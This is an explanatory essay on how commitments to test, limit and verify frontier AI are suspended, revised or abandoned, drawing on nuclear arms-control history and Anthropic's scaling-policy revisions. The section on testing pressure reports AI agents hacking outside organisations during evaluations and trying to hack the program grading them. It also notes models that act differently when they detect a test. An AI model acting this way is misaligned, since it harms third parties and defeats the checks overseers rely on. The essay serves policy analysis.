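# Suspending commitments to test, limit and verify frontier AI

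## What it means to suspend an AI commitment

An AI commitment is a promise by a company or a government to test its most capable AI models, to limit how it builds them, or to disclose what it finds. Companies make these promises in their published policies and in accords with governments. Legislatures write them into law, and researchers have drafted treaties that would extend them to states. Suspending a commitment means setting it aside temporarily without formally ending it. This usually happens when a developer or a state wants to build or try out a new system that an earlier promise restricts.

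### Who builds frontier models, and how

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Few organisations can build one. *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (Olson, 2026) names four top American developers: Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Google, which makes Gemini; and SpaceX, which makes Grok. Chinese startups make most of the best open models, which other companies can adapt for themselves. Computing power is also concentrated, with about 72 per cent of it since 2022 going to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). A promise to hold back frontier AI therefore depends on a handful of companies and, if it is to work across borders, mainly on two governments.

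A developer makes a model in a *training run*, which has two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict vast amounts of text and other data. This takes weeks or months and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). In post-training, the developer refines the model, often by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* describes the process as building a large computer, pretraining a model on it, and then drawing out the abilities that pre-training has left latent. Engineers call the computing work that goes into training or running a model *compute*, and count it in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that the largest known run, for Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and that training compute for frontier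 language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

An *evaluation* is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces, illustrates the dangers that evaluators look for: whether a model could give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without human supervision, or evade its developer's control. A developer can fully keep a promise to test and still learn little, because models often do well in controlled tests and worse in real conditions, a problem that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the "evaluation gap". Some models can also tell a test from real use and change their behaviour accordingly, as AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* noted.

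### Training, internal use and release

Commitments about training take effect earliest, before a dangerous ability exists. The simplest is a *training cap*, a limit on the compute used to train one model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) uses such a cap as one of its test cases, partly because the size of a pre-training run is sometimes used as a proxy for risk.

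Training compute is becoming a less reliable proxy for a model's capability. California's law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, including post-training. In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year did not exceed this threshold. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, pointed out that this is a problem for agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters. OpenAI has proposed limits based instead on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text, but Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, objects that loss does not capture what reinforcement learning adds. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss, about 0.904, yet they score 127 and 142.5 on an index of capability, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report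 on Kaplan's data.

*Internal deployment* is a developer's use of a model inside the company, before or without public release. Developers increasingly use their best models internally to automate AI research. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) find in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that outsiders have little oversight of internal deployment. A developer can therefore use a model to help build its successor without breaking any promise about release. According to IT之家, Kaplan's suggestions include a delay before a developer uses a new frontier model to do this. California requires large developers to assess the risks of internal use. According to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), it is an open question whether the European Union's AI Act covers internal use at all.

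Release is the easiest point for outsiders to check, since everyone can see when a model comes out. Evaluations have also had their most settled role at this point, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes how their results inform the decision to release. California's law requires a large developer to publish summaries of its risk assessments before or when a new frontier model reaches customers. But a check at release comes late, because the model already exists and the company's own staff may have worked with it for months.

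### Five ways a commitment ends

People use "suspend", "drop" and "break" loosely about commitments, but a promise can stop constraining a party in five quite different ways.

A party *suspends* a promise when it sets the promise aside but says or implies that it will resume it later. The promise formally remains in place. If the party gives no date or condition for resuming it, outsiders may be unable to tell whether the promise is suspended or has ended.

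*Revision* means that the author of a promise rewrites it. A company can do this alone with its own safety policy, as Anthropic did in 2026 when it abandoned its pledge to pause training. The Californian law that AGORA reproduces restricts revision only lightly. A large developer that materially changes its published safety framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification, so for up to a month the public may be reading a policy that the company has already replaced.

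A commitment *expires* when it ends on its own terms. In Plan A, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, the United States and China pause frontier development in 2035 and restart in 2040 without breaking any commitment. Other commitments end on a condition instead of a date, so it matters a good deal who decides whether the condition holds. According to Siasat's *Amid safety and security concerns, OpenAI delays latest model*, OpenAI said in September 2026 that it would resume training its most advanced models only once it was "confident" of additional safeguards, which left the judgement with OpenAI.

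*Withdrawal* means leaving an agreement by the procedure it sets out. Treaties commonly require a *notice period*, the time between announcing a withdrawal and being free of the agreement. A party commits a *breach* when it breaks a commitment it still claims to accept. Breach is the only one of the five that depends on concealment or on a dispute about what the promise meant. California's law addresses concealment by forbidding a large developer from making materially false or misleading statements about its compliance with its own framework.

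The word "pause" can also cause confusion, because pausing work is different from suspending a commitment. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported that Anthropic had put off pre-training its next model until at least January 2027. The company paused its work but did not suspend a commitment. Suspending a commitment to hold back usually lets the work go ahead.

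### Two kinds of testing pressure

One reason to suspend a commitment is to build or try a new system without oversight. The system may offer a commercial or military lead, or the party may want to know what the system can do before anyone else does. Scher and Thiergart assume that some states will see a strategic benefit in violating an agreement on AI. Often a party can avoid oversight without a violation, because the rule has a *testing exception*, a clause that exempts research or safety testing. California's law has a small one. A developer does not "deploy" a model by giving it to a third party mainly for development or evaluation, so doing this does not trigger the duty to publish a report. The exception is sensible because outside testers need access before release, but it also gives a developer a motive to call its work testing for as long as it can.

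The other pressure arises when the tests themselves become dangerous. Testing whether a model can break into computer systems requires letting it try, and in 2026 several models tried to break into other people's systems. OpenAI disclosed in July that its AI had hacked the startup Hugging Face. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, Anthropic then reviewed 141,000 of its own evaluation runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations. Google later reported three intrusions by Gemini during a test of its hacking skills. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the agents in the Hugging Face case attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that was grading them. OpenAI and Anthropic both halted part of their training that summer (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*; Nolan,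 2026, *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*).

The two pressures call for different remedies. A party that wants to escape oversight needs to be monitored, while a party whose tests have become dangerous may need permission to stop them. Stopping can conflict with the party's promise to test. It can then keep the commitment by holding the model back, or break it by releasing the model with less testing than it promised.

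### A simple model of the incentive

The following model is an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Suppose that a party to an agreement gains an advantage *g* for every month of unrestrained work. The others need *d* months to notice and a further *r* months to respond, and their response imposes a cost *C*. Leaving pays when

*g*(*d* + *r*) > *C*.

Suppose *g* = 1, *C* = 6 and *r* = 3, with advantage and cost in the same units. If the others take two months to notice, the party would gain 1 × (2 + 3) = 5 by leaving, which is less than the 6 it would lose, so it stays. If they take five months, it would gain 8, so it leaves. It breaks even when *d* = *C*/*g* − *r*, which is three months here.

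A notice period removes the advantage of surprise. If a party must announce its withdrawal three months ahead, the others have all the time they need to respond before its unrestrained work begins. This is one reason a party determined to gain a lead might breach the commitment rather than withdraw from it.

The response time depends partly on the design of the agreement. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers agreements in which the chips enforce the rules. Under such an agreement, a state that has secretly found a way around the restrictions may gain a longer lead, because its rival still has to find a way to unlock its own chips.

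Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, develops a much fuller version for a mutual pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. If the follower secretly resumes, the leader keeps its lead only if the time to detect the breach plus the time to respond is shorter than the time the follower needs to catch up, unless the pause is due to end sooner anyway. Because both countries keep adding chips during the pause, the catch-up time shrinks, in Gan's example from 12 months at the start to 8.61 after a year and 5.74 after two. Inspectors who take ten months to find a violation would therefore be fast enough at the start but too slow a year later. A rise in *g* has roughly the same effect in the simple inequality. At *g* = 1.5, even detection after two months fails to deter, since 1.5 × 5 = 7.5.

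Gan also finds that detection can remove the incentive to cheat without being close to certain. In the example, the payoffs are 2.5 for keeping the agreement, 3.2 for a secret advance that succeeds and 1.0 for one that the other side catches in time. With those payoffs, a 32 per cent chance of timely detection makes the expected payoff from cheating no higher than the payoff from complying. But at that rate, a country that cheats anyway would still succeed about two times in three. These figures rest on assumed payoffs and an illustrative scenario, so the direction of the effects is more reliable than their size.

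A party may leave because it wants a lead, or because it fears that a rival has already left. Often the loss *C* from leaving is that the others resume their own work. If the party believes they have already resumed, *C* drops to zero and it gains by leaving, however good the inspectors are. Even a suspicion can be enough to make it leave. If the party puts the chance that its rival has left at *p*, its expected loss is (1 − *p*)*C*. In the earlier case where the party stayed, with 5 to gain and 6 to lose, it would leave if it put that chance above one in six. In Gan's model, too, both countries may race ahead even with monitoring in place, because neither wants to be the one that waits.

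Companies reason similarly. A report summarised by Fudan University argues that a laboratory that stops alone falls behind its competitors without making the world safer. It therefore proposes a pause only if laboratories in several countries stop together under *verification*, the means by which each party checks that the others are keeping their commitments. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a full stop, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. Verification shortens the time in which a party can gain by cheating, and it gives honest parties a reason to stay in the agreement.

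### Four questions to put to a commitment

The inequality doesn't cover who decides to suspend a commitment or what happens afterwards. A full description also includes who could suspend the commitment, what led them to do so, who could see the suspension, and what it took to restore the commitment.

Who can suspend an AI commitment depends largely on who wrote it. A company's leadership can suspend the company's own policy. Suspending a law normally takes a legislature or an official with the power to grant exemptions, and suspending a treaty takes a government willing to do so openly. When fewer people have to agree to a suspension, the commitment does less to hold them to anything beyond what they already intend to do.

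A developer's motive for suspending a commitment is the hardest thing to establish, because different motives look alike from outside. A developer that wants a lead has reason to cite a rival's progress or the needs of safety research, and sometimes it will be telling the truth. Timing can help, since a suspension that follows a dangerous test suggests a different motive from one that comes just before a product launch.

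The value of *d* depends on who could see the suspension, and outsiders can see little of what happens inside AI companies. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, a 2026 study, observes that internal use produces none of the public signals that a release does. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) reports that researchers had located the facilities holding only 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, though they could trace 15.7 million to an owner. Knowing who owns a chip reveals little about what it is computing. California's emergency services office receives regular summaries of the risks of internal use, but the law exempts these summaries from public records requests. Amodei proposes an *embedded evaluator*, an outside assessor with lasting, employee-like access inside an AI company, who could notice a change of course in days.

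Restoring the wording of a suspended commitment may be easier than undoing what happened during the suspension. A developer that reinstates a training cap after six months still has the model it trained in the meantime, so its rivals may ask it to lock the model away, share what it learned, or wait while they catch up. In Gan's model, a secret advance that goes unanswered is final, with no later round in which the two countries could repair the agreement.

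## Arms agreements that states suspended or left

Nuclear arms control has the longest record of governments promising not to test or build a weapon and later changing their minds. In 1961 the Soviet Union ended an informal halt to nuclear testing. In 2002 the United States left a treaty that restricted the testing of missile defences, and in 2023 Russia suspended a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. Each government announced its decision, so inspectors did not have to detect a violation.

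### The test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

Between 1953 and 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom held 231 atmospheric nuclear tests, and public fear of radioactive fallout grew (Burr and Montford, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, 2003). The Soviet Union announced a unilateral halt in March 1958. That summer, experts from both sides met in Geneva and concluded that 170 control posts could detect atmospheric tests down to one kiloton and 90 per cent of underground tests down to five kilotons. The next day US President Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year from the start of treaty talks, unless the Soviet Union resumed testing (*Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts*, 1958). He was willing to renew the halt each year if an inspection system was working and wider arms control was making progress.

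The 1958 moratorium on nuclear testing rested on public statements alone because the negotiators never agreed on an inspection system. It had no common text and no notice period. The United States and Britain stopped testing on 31 October 1958, but the Soviet Union continued into November. In *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons*, Eisenhower (1958) declared that this freed the United States from its offer, but he continued the suspension "for the time being". The Soviet Union then stopped testing too.

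During 1959 the United States extended its testing halt to 31 December, and Britain did the same, Time reported. The Soviet government instead pledged, with no end date, not to test unless the "Western Powers" resumed, according to *Atom Tests* (The Press, 1959). On 29 December Eisenhower (1959), in *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*, let the American pledge lapse. He considered the United States free to resume testing, but promised to announce any resumption first. The country refrained from weapons tests for another 20 months.

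France had not promised to stop testing. Its officials said in August 1959 that the voluntary ban did not bind them, *French Bomb* reported. France exploded its first bomb in the Sahara in February 1960. After the fourth French test, the Soviet delegate in Geneva threatened that his country would resume testing if France or any other Western power tested again. He accused Britain and America of benefiting from the French results, which both denied, according to *Test Ban Talks* (The Press, 1961). The French tests released the Soviet Union from its pledge only if "Western Powers" included France, and the three governments had no agreed text to settle that.

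Nor had they agreed on what counted as a test. In June 1959 designers at Los Alamos, an American weapons laboratory, found that several weapons in or near service might not be safe if their conventional explosive went off by accident at a single point. The usual way to find out was a nuclear test. Thorn and Westervelt (1987) report in *Hydronuclear Experiments* that the laboratory instead fired weapon assemblies containing too little uranium or plutonium for a nuclear explosion, and increased the amount in small steps until a slight chain reaction appeared. Eisenhower approved the plan, and at the end of December 1959 Los Alamos received word that such an experiment was "not a nuclear weapon test". The laboratory carried out 35 of them underground, the largest releasing as much nuclear energy as four-tenths of a pound of high explosive. The government did not announce them, and hardly anyone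 outside Los Alamos noticed until a former presidential adviser published a memoir in 1976.

This was a testing exception that one party wrote for itself in secret. It improved safety, because the laboratory used the results to modify one weapon design. When a bomber later crashed at Palomares in Spain, the explosive in one such bomb detonated without a nuclear yield. Thorn and Westervelt estimated that a significant nuclear explosion would have been more than a thousand times as likely without the modification. They were writing for the laboratory that ran the experiments, and they concluded that a test ban can get a nuclear power into serious trouble, so they were not neutral judges of a ban's drawbacks.

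The exception also tended to grow. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American weapons programme, had promised that no experiment would exceed one pound of explosive equivalent. By 7 August 1961 its chairman wanted to raise the limit to one ton, and Kennedy (1961), in *Memorandum from President Kennedy to Bundy*, thought the government should consider it. In the late 1970s, American officials preparing for a comprehensive test ban settled on a limit of 100 pounds for the experiments it would allow.

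The Soviet Union announced on 30 August 1961 that it would resume nuclear testing, and began two days later. It cited the crisis over Germany and Berlin, which the White House (1961) called a pretext. According to a secret American intelligence estimate, *Implications of the Soviet Resumption of Nuclear Testing* (Office of the Historian, 1961), the Soviet military had growing technical reasons to test, of which missile defence was probably the most urgent. Soviet leaders had probably expected the Americans to resume first and take the blame, but by July or August it was clear that this would not happen soon. The Berlin crisis then added a political motive. The analysts thought that Moscow had decided in late July, but that preparations at the test site had been under way for many months. If so, the Berlin crisis explains the timing of the tests better than the wish to test.

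Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, first proposed an immediate end to atmospheric tests (Kennedy and Macmillan, 1961, *Joint Statement With Prime Minister Macmillan Proposing a Three-Power Agreement*). Two days later, Kennedy ordered underground American tests to resume (Kennedy, 1961, *Statement by the President on Ordering Resumption of Underground Nuclear Tests*). By the first American explosion in mid-September, the United States had announced ten Soviet tests. Atmospheric tests took much longer to prepare. Kennedy said in an address on 2 March 1962 that they would begin in late April, nearly eight months after the Soviet series had started (White House, 1962, *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament*). The Soviet Union had by then finished more than 40 tests.

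In the simple model of the incentive to leave, the Americans' detection time *d* was close to zero, because an explosion is hard to hide. Their response time *r*, for the tests they considered most important, was almost eight months, because the preparations for the explosion had stayed secret and the American test organisation had decayed. Thorn and Westervelt write that much of the testing expertise at Los Alamos had dispersed within a year of the halt. Kennedy said that his government had looked into keeping laboratories on standby and found it impossible, because good scientists will not keep preparing an experiment that may never happen.

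Kennedy feared what a second series of Soviet tests could achieve if the West made no progress, although he did not think the first had given Moscow nuclear superiority. He drew the lesson "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium". His government could not rule out that the Soviet Union had tested secretly during the moratorium, and Moscow could not check what Los Alamos was doing underground. Either leader could end the moratorium with a public statement, and both were under pressure from their own military to do so.

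It took almost two years to restore any limit, and in 1961 and 1962 the two sides tested more than 200 weapons. The Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962 renewed their interest in a treaty, but they still disagreed about inspections. The United States first wanted about 20 a year on Soviet territory and later treated 8 to 10 as enough, though Kennedy was willing to accept five or six. The Soviet Union would accept two or three. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered how weak his country was. In early 1963 Kennedy postponed underground tests for a while to help the talks (Kennedy 1963, *Statement by the President on Postponing Underground Testing in Nevada*), but he kept the programme ready and refused another indefinite halt.

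The treaty of August 1963 avoided the dispute over inspections by banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water while leaving underground testing legal. Article IV, which NTI's *Partial Test Ban Treaty* reproduces, lets a party leave on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. Burr and Montford judge the treaty a success for public health but a failure as arms control, because underground tests became routine. France and China did not join and went on to test in the atmosphere.

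### Leaving the ABM Treaty in order to test

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles. Among other things, it barred both countries from developing, testing or deploying such defences at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers. It provided for no inspections, because the Soviet Union feared espionage, so each side relied on satellites and other intelligence instead (Baker, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, 2023). The treaty had no end date, but either party could leave on six months' notice by citing extraordinary events.

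By 2001 George W. Bush's administration wanted missile defences that the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did not allow. According to the Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group, officials described the limits on testing as the most immediate conflict but could not say exactly when their plans would break the treaty. In October the defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, gave examples in remarks published by the Acronym Institute. He said, for example, that the Pentagon had kept a ship's Aegis radar from tracking a missile target and an interceptor in a test because someone might have called it a violation.

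The example was weaker than it sounded. The Arms Control Association reported that the test had already been delayed for technical reasons. When a journalist asked Rumsfeld whether his announcement had been incomplete, he replied, "Well, if it was, I'm sorry." An earlier Pentagon report had also found that the Aegis radar could not support defence against long-range missiles. The treaty did obstruct the wider programme, but the government had little evidence that it was already doing the programme much harm.

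Bush gave formal notice of withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty on 13 December 2001. The withdrawal clause required the United States to name the extraordinary events behind its decision, but gave the other party no power to reject that reason. According to the Arms Control Association, the diplomatic note cited states and other groups that were seeking weapons of mass destruction and long-range missiles. The administration was more direct in public about what it wanted. Bush called the treaty a hindrance to the government in *Remarks Announcing the United States Withdrawal From the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty* (2001), and Rumsfeld said that leaving would allow the United States to conduct tests (Garamone, *Rumsfeld Says ABM Withdrawal Is Right Move*, 2001).

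A notice period does little to deter withdrawal if the other side has decided not to use it. Russia had six months' notice that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty, but did little to penalize it for leaving. In *Pres. Putin's Response to US ABM Withdrawal* (2001), President Putin accepted that the treaty allowed the withdrawal, but called the decision mistaken and warned of a "legal vacuum" in arms control. His restraint appeared to reflect a wish to protect improved relations with Washington, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Putin Takes High Road Over ABM Pact Withdrawal* (2001).

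The US withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty took effect in June 2002, and the United States and Russia never restored the treaty's limits. About two years after the withdrawal, the Pentagon was installing interceptors in Alaska while again postponing the first test of two crucial components, according to the Arms Control Association's *New Delays in U.S. Missile Defense*. The United States had left the treaty partly to gain freedom to test, but it was preparing to deploy the system before those tests had taken place.

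### New START, from suspension to expiry

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited their long-range nuclear weapons and had much stronger verification. The parties exchanged data on the location of their missiles and bombers and sent inspectors to check it. Baker explains that inspectors could even count the warheads on a missile, because the host opened the missile's front end and draped a soft cover over the contents to hide their design. The treaty had a ten-year term, which the parties extended once by five years.

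Inspections under the New START treaty stopped in 2020 because of Covid-19 and never resumed. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation and accused the United States of breaking the treaty, as Finke recounts in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026). Russia could have withdrawn on three months' notice, but suspending allowed it to stop cooperating at once while still saying it would respect the numerical limits. The United States later withheld some of its own data in response.

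Both countries could still observe missile silos, submarines in port and bomber bases by satellite, but they could no longer directly count the warheads on each missile. The Moscow Treaty of 2002 had earlier raised a similar problem, because it had no verification of its own and relied on inspections under START I, the predecessor of New START. Baker reports that American intelligence did not expect to verify Russian compliance confidently once START I ended, but expected Russia to comply anyway because a large arsenal is expensive to maintain. After 2023, each country's confidence that the other was keeping to the warhead limits similarly depended more on judgements about motives than on observation.

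New START expired in February 2026 with Russia's suspension still in place. The treaty could not be extended again, and Russia never had to decide whether to return or withdraw. A suspension that lasts until an agreement expires has the same effect as withdrawing from it, but without a notice period.

Some treaties specify in advance when parties may suspend commitments. START I let either side suspend almost all of the treaty's verification during an "operational dispersal", when a country scatters its nuclear forces so that they can survive an attack. According to Baker, the parties agreed to do this only rarely and in a crisis, but set no limit on how long it could last. Verification could therefore be suspended when each side would most want to know what the other was doing.

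### North Korea's disputed exit

States disagree about whether North Korea ever left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). After inspectors found that it had produced more plutonium than it declared, North Korea gave notice of withdrawal in 1993, then reversed course before the notice period ended. In 2003 it announced its withdrawal again, citing American hostility and a resolution by the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The treaty requires three months' notice, but North Korea argued that it had only paused its first notice, with one day left to run. Finke notes that many parties do not recognise the exit, and the United States treats North Korea as a member in violation of the treaty. The dispute did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons. Inspectors detected the problem early, but the other states failed to agree on an effective response.

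### What AI researchers take from the record

Baker examines whether states could verify an agreement on AI and is cautiously optimistic. The study covers treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, limits on American and Russian arsenals, and test bans. In each group, the strongest verification system in wide use has no known major failure. Under weaker systems, inspectors missed secret nuclear facilities in Iraq, Iran, Libya and Syria because their agreements concentrated on sites that a state had declared. Baker concedes that successfully hidden violations would not appear in the record.

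The strongest verification systems all grew out of weaker ones. The United States and the Soviet Union first relied on satellites alone, then accepted inspections for intermediate-range missiles and later for long-range ones. Baker therefore recommends starting with a limited system for AI that states can strengthen quickly when they have the political will. He also calls for ways to inspect AI chips without exposing their users' secrets.

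This record offers more evidence about catching violations than about preventing departures. New START was in the group with the best verification, yet Russia suspended it. The United States left the ABM Treaty, which had no inspections, for reasons other than suspected cheating. Good verification would have helped most in the test moratorium, where neither side could check the other's preparations or small experiments. Even then, the Soviet military would still have wanted to test.

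Finke examines how agreements end by surveying eight sets of treaties on naval power, nuclear and biological weapons, the climate and the ozone layer. None states the conditions under which the whole agreement has served its purpose and can end. They mostly deal with a state that wants to leave early. Finke scores "extraordinary events" clauses high for protecting national sovereignty but low for verifiability, and considers them a poor guide to whether the danger has passed.

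Finke argues that a state with no acceptable way to leave an agreement is more likely to break it, and recommends a withdrawal clause for an AI treaty mainly because a country outside the treaty might catch up. France was outside the nuclear test moratorium, and its tests gave the Soviet Union a grievance that the Americans and British could not remove by keeping their own promises.

### Where the comparison fails

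Governments controlled the weapons in all of these cases. Los Alamos sought the president's approval for experiments that released less energy than a pound of explosive, whereas AI companies plan their own training runs. A government would need power over its AI developers before it could promise other countries that those developers would stop. Baker treats the involvement of private companies partly as a similarity, since nuclear inspectors have long visited commercial power plants. But a power company's business does not depend on making what the treaty restricts. Finke expects AI companies to work hard to satisfy the formal conditions for lifting a limit, regardless of what those conditions were meant to achieve.

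AI software is also harder to track than a missile or a stock of uranium. Enriching uranium leaves particles that inspectors can detect, and Baker finds no obvious equivalent for AI. Nuclear inspectors have never had to judge compliance from computer code or a trained model. A country can show that it has destroyed a missile, but a developer that deletes a model may have kept a copy. Chips are easier to track because the most advanced ones come from a highly concentrated supply chain, so Baker's proposals focus on them.

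AI also changes faster. Six months' notice gave Russia enough time to respond to the end of the ABM Treaty because American missile defences took years to build. Finke puts the American lead over China in AI at about seven months, and reports that the fastest-built frontier data centre took around four months. Six months' notice would use up most of that lead, and a response as slow as the American return to atmospheric testing in 1962 would take longer than the lead lasts.

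## Anthropic's pledge to pause training, 2023 to 2026

In September 2023 Anthropic promised to stop training more powerful models whenever its safeguards fell behind what the models could do. The promise was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a public document on how the company manages catastrophic risks. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI. Anthropic removed the pledge from its policy in February 2026. Because it was the only party to the pledge, there were no other parties to hold it to an agreed text, as there are when a state leaves a treaty.

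### How the pledge worked

The policy consisted of if-then promises, as Anthropic (2026) explained when it replaced them. If a model reached a certain capability, such as enough knowledge of biology to help someone make a dangerous weapon, Anthropic would have to adopt a stricter set of safeguards against misuse of the model and theft of its *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anthropic called each set an AI Safety Level, or ASL. It described ASL-2, for the models of 2023, and ASL-3, the next level, in considerable detail. It left ASL-4 and beyond largely undefined, hoping to define them once it knew more about what such models could do.

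In the 2023 text of its policy, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic committed to pause scaling or delay release whenever its ability to scale outran its ability to follow the safety procedures. It had to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that counts efficiency gains as well as the amount of computation, or after three months of improvements in post-training. The tests had to give warning while a model was still a sixfold increase in scale away from a dangerous level of capability.

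Anthropic hoped the pledge would push its own staff to build safeguards in time, and that other companies and eventually legislators would copy it. It already suspected it could not meet the most demanding levels alone, so the pledge relied partly on its expectation that governments would see the danger and help by the time its models needed those levels.

### Revisions before 2026

Anthropic first loosened the policy after failing to follow it exactly. In October 2024 it admitted four lapses, which Anthropic (2026) still lists in its history of the policy, but judged that they had posed minimal risk. For example, it had finished one round of tests three days late and had designed one group of tests without the sixfold margin. Version 2.0, which it published the same month, relaxed both of the requirements it had missed in these cases, extending the three-month interval to six months and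 dropping the fixed margin. There was a technical case for both changes, because the short interval had encouraged rushed testing and nobody could yet calculate such a margin with confidence.

Version 2.0 tightened the policy in other places. It added a threshold for models that could significantly speed up AI research and brought in outside experts to comment on the company's assessments. But a model that could copy itself and survive without human help would no longer trigger stricter safeguards automatically. Anthropic would instead test it further and speed up its preparation of those safeguards. Under ASL-3, a model on general release had to withstand intensive attempts to break its safeguards, but the new version exempted internal use, safety testing and trusted users from this requirement and called only for access controls and monitoring.

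The same version widened an escape clause. Williams and Freund trace it to a 2023 footnote that allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. From 2024, Anthropic could also loosen them if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. The change made the pledge conditional on what rivals did, although many readers continued to treat it as absolute. OpenAI's framework has a similar clause.

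In March 2025, version 2.1 of the policy dropped Anthropic's 2023 promise to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. Anthropic reached ASL-3 in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4, which its evaluators thought might help novices make biological weapons. The company had still not worked out the tests meant to warn of ASL-4. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company's main history page did not mention the dropped promise, which readers could find only in a marked-up comparison of the two texts. A spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was "outdated".

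Anthropic released version 2.2 in the same month as Opus 4. It narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which no longer required protection against model theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the relevant danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that they were more likely to get one by defeating a model's filters than by stealing it. Despite these changes, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still opened by describing the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards.

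In February 2026 Anthropic abolished one of its remaining thresholds, AI R&D-4, which described a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. If a model crossed it, Anthropic had to write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had dealt with the risk that the model might pursue goals of its own. Two weeks before abolishing the threshold, on 10 February, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but conceded that ruling this out was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like.

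### What version 3.0 kept and what it dropped

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends to the whole industry.

| Capability of the model | What Anthropic promised to do alone | What it recommended to every frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic technical training to make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Argue convincingly that neither users nor thieves of the model become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
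| Helping expert teams to make new weapons that could do far more damage than Covid-19 | Apply protections of similar strength to more uses, and brief policymakers on the worst dangers | Make the same argument to a higher standard, probably with security against theft by state-level attackers |
| Sabotaging important work to which the model has access | Describe the model's abilities, the monitoring and the risk in public reports | Argue convincingly that AI systems will not carry out such sabotage |
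| Automating AI research or dramatically speeding it up | Run ambitious security projects, log all critical development work, test the model's behaviour, and publish reports with outside review | Argue convincingly that states, malicious employees (including the chief executive) and the AI itself will not cause a catastrophe |

Anthropic changed its future commitments but did not weaken any protection already in place. According to Williams and Freund, the company used to start from a high standard that it could lower if rivals lagged behind. Now it starts from a lower standard and raises it if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic also dropped AI R&D-4, the promise of an affirmative case, and nuclear and radiological weapons as a risk category.

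An appendix about competitors still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations. Both concern a "highly capable" model, which version 3.0 defined as one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. In the first, Anthropic has such a model or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay until it can argue convincingly that it has contained the risk, or until it loses its lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, and it will delay until it matches them. Anthropic will also make a significant effort to copy any better safeguard it could adopt at similar cost, but it will not necessarily delay to do so.

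The appendix does not require Anthropic to delay if less careful competitors would then set the pace, which is the situation it rewrote the policy to prepare for. Anthropic can also go ahead when it is unsure, because both promises depend on good evidence about other companies, which it concedes it will often lack.

### Reports in place of a pause

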